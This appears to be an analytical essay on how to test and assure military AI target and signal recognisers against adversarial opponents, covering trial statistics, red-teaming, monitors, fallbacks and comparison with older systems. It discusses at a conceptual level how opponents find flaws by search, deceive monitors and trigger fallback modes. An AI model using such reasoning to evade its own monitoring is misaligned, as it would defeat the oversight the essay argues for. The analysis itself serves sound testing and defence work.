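*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implied. Such attacks required a lot of knowledge about the target system, and cheaper methods of hiding often worked as well. The point about cheaper methods has held up, as the reports from Ukraine describe noise, spoofing and fibre-optic cables. The point about knowledge is weaker than it was. Attackers have since hidden a drone from real detectors using substitute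 networks and a precomputed waveform, although at a range of a few metres, and AI systems can now do much of the skilled work.

The most recent official evidence is about whether Pentagon AI projects follow procedures. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of these projects, some of which identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when not knowing is excusable. Still, the Pentagon's case for relying on AI in the field depends on monitoring,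 and the office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a missile's target recogniser succeeds in all n of its trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 299 trials, the chance is just under 5%, so testers who see no failures in about 300 trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate bound.

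A few failures don't ruin the series, but they make it longer.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show less than 1% | Trials needed to show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These bounds hold only if trials are independent, and field trials rarely are. If a team flies 30 passes a day for ten days, with the same weather, receiver setup and jammer settings throughout each day, passes on the same day tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 300 passes give about as much information as 19 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.5). With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%, not 1%. If all the passes on a given day always succeeded or failed together, the team would have only ten independent trials and the bound would be 26%.

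Simulation can supply the missing thousands of trials cheaply, and the manual encourages mixing live and simulated tests. The bound then applies to simulated conditions, which can differ greatly from real ones. One network identified 61% of simulated signals but 23% of real transmissions. Simulated trials are better for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce with real radios, than for proving that there are none.

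### When the opponent picks the conditions

The calculation also assumes that the enemy will present conditions in the same proportions as the test did. If one jamming condition in a thousand makes the recogniser fail every time, the chance that 300 randomly chosen trials miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 3,000 trials, the chance is still about 5%. If conditions arrived at random, this flaw would cause failure in about one engagement in a thousand, but an opponent who finds it can use it in every engagement.

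An opponent who tries one random condition a day, and can see whether it worked, needs about 690 days for an even chance of finding a flaw that affects one condition in 1,000. If the defender changes the software every 100 days, and each change moves the flaw, the opponent has less than a 10% chance of finding it before each change. Ten units each trying one condition a day would have a 63% chance in the same period. An opponent with a captured receiver and a computer that tests a thousand conditions a second would probably find the flaw within seconds by random search, and gradient methods could be faster. A trial's result therefore means more when the enemy can't see the system's outputs and when the software changes often, neither of which is a property of the network.

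Ten factors such as jammer type, range, terrain and receiver gain, each at four settings, give over a million combinations. Combinatorial testing, which the manual recommends, selects a few dozen trials in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once. This is an efficient way to catch a failure that needs two particular settings. A failure that needs four particular settings occurs in one combination in 256, so 30 trials have about a one in nine chance of including it.

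Having people play the enemy gets closer to the real problem, but reporting only their most successful attack can exaggerate a weakness. Suppose a red team tries 20 jamming settings ten times each and reports the worst, when every setting actually causes failure 10% of the time. About three times in four, at least one setting will cause three or more failures by chance, and the team will report a failure rate of at least 30%. To avoid this, the team can search freely, then freeze its best attack and run it in fresh trials. Twenty failures in 50 fresh trials would be solid evidence of a weakness. With no failures in 50, the team could be 95% confident that the attack works less than 6% of the time, but it would not know whether a better attack exists.

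### The case that assurance is impossible

People who reject assurance altogether argue that the opponent acts after testing ends and can choose a condition the trial left out, however many it included. Learned systems also have large numbers of inputs on which nobody knows how they will behave. The record of published defences supports this argument, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Mathematical certificates don't provide assurance either, because for radio classifiers they cover only perturbations well below the noise.

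If fully accepted, the argument would also rule out relying on conventional radars, which have faced adaptive opponents since the Second World War. Forces rely on them anyway, within limits they have learned. A reasonable objection is that engineers can often work out from physics how a conventional radar will fail and how much jamming power that takes, whereas nobody can list the ways a large network will fail. But the opponent also has limits, such as transmitter power, distance, time and knowledge of the target, and a trial can cover the conditions that those limits allow. I find the argument convincing against any claim that a system will work whatever the enemy does, but much less convincing against a claim that it will work under specified conditions, which is all the 2023 directive requires.

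### Assurance inside stated limits

The American rules assume that a force can rely on a learned system if testers state the conditions they covered, someone watches for departures from those conditions, the system can fall back on something simpler, and testing resumes when anything changes. Similarly, pilots know the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft has proved safe and stay within them.

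The difficulty is that the weather doesn't try to push the aircraft outside its limits. An opponent does, and may be able to deceive the monitor as well as the classifier. The arithmetic shows how much depends on the monitor. Suppose a learned classifier is right 90% of the time in tested conditions and 10% of the time under attack, and that a simpler fallback is right 70% of the time in both. If the monitor catches two-thirds of the attacks, about what the best of the radio alarms managed against an attacker who knew about it, accuracy under attack is

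(2/3 × 70%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 50%

The learned system with its monitor and fallback is then more accurate than the fallback alone only if the opponent attacks less than half of the signals. If the monitor catches every attack, the opponent can reduce accuracy to 70% at worst. If it catches none, the break-even point drops to a quarter of the signals. These figures ignore false alarms, which lower accuracy when nobody is attacking.

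An opponent may only need to trigger the system's fallback mode. If that mode is to hold fire, the opponent can protect a launcher by triggering it. The fallback therefore needs trials against the same red team that tests the learned system, because it may be a new weakness that the force has not measured.

Monitoring after the fact works only if someone notices the failures. Suppose a system normally errs 5% of the time and an enemy technique raises that to 50%. A rule that sounds an alarm when there are four or more errors in the last ten engagements has about an 83% chance of detecting the change within ten engagements, during which the system will fail about five times. Its false alarm rate is about one in a thousand for each set of ten. The rule is practical and effective for a missile if a drone films its hits, but useless for a drone detector, because the crew never learns about the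 drones it missed.

This position is strongest for systems whose errors show up soon, that have a working fallback, and that have people assigned to monitor them. The GAO's survey is a reason to check that people are assigned rather than assume it. A force that skips the monitoring has only the original trial as evidence, and the enemy will have had time to study the weapon since then.

### Judging a system by what it replaces

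Many of the older tools that commanders would use instead of learned systems perform poorly. Reflectors costing less than $100 hid a walking person from a conventional radar. Hand-written rules for sorting radar pulses fail when a radar changes its frequency from pulse to pulse. If a learned recogniser makes half as many errors as the rules it replaces, keeping it out of service until it meets a stricter standard leads to avoidable deaths. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument in January, telling an audience at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

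The principle is sound, but applying it fairly takes more testing than its supporters usually expect. If a new system fails 5% of the time and the old one fails 10%, testers need about 435 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both systems on the same signals reduces that number.

Trials also have to test each system against an opponent who has adapted to it. Enemies have had decades to learn the weaknesses of conventional radars and perhaps a few months to learn those of a new learned recogniser, so a comparison using today's jamming favours the recogniser. Giving a red team equal time to attack both would correct for this.

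Systems with equal failure rates can also carry different risks. Suppose a force fires 100 missiles and each has a 5% chance of failing on its own. About five will fail, and the chance that more than 20 do is practically zero. Now suppose all 100 run the same network, and there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found the condition that defeats it. The expected number of failures is still five, but one time in twenty the whole salvo misses. Firing a few extra missiles can make up for independent failures but not for a defeated network. Including some conventional seekers in the salvo would help in that case.

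Older equipment can also fail abruptly, as satellite-guided weapons do under jamming, so the difference between it and learned systems is one of degree. The ways older systems fail are usually better known. An operator who sees noise fill a radar screen knows that the radar has stopped working, but a classifier that names the wrong emitter with 95% confidence gives no such sign. A fair comparison would therefore count errors that the operator misses separately from those the operator notices.
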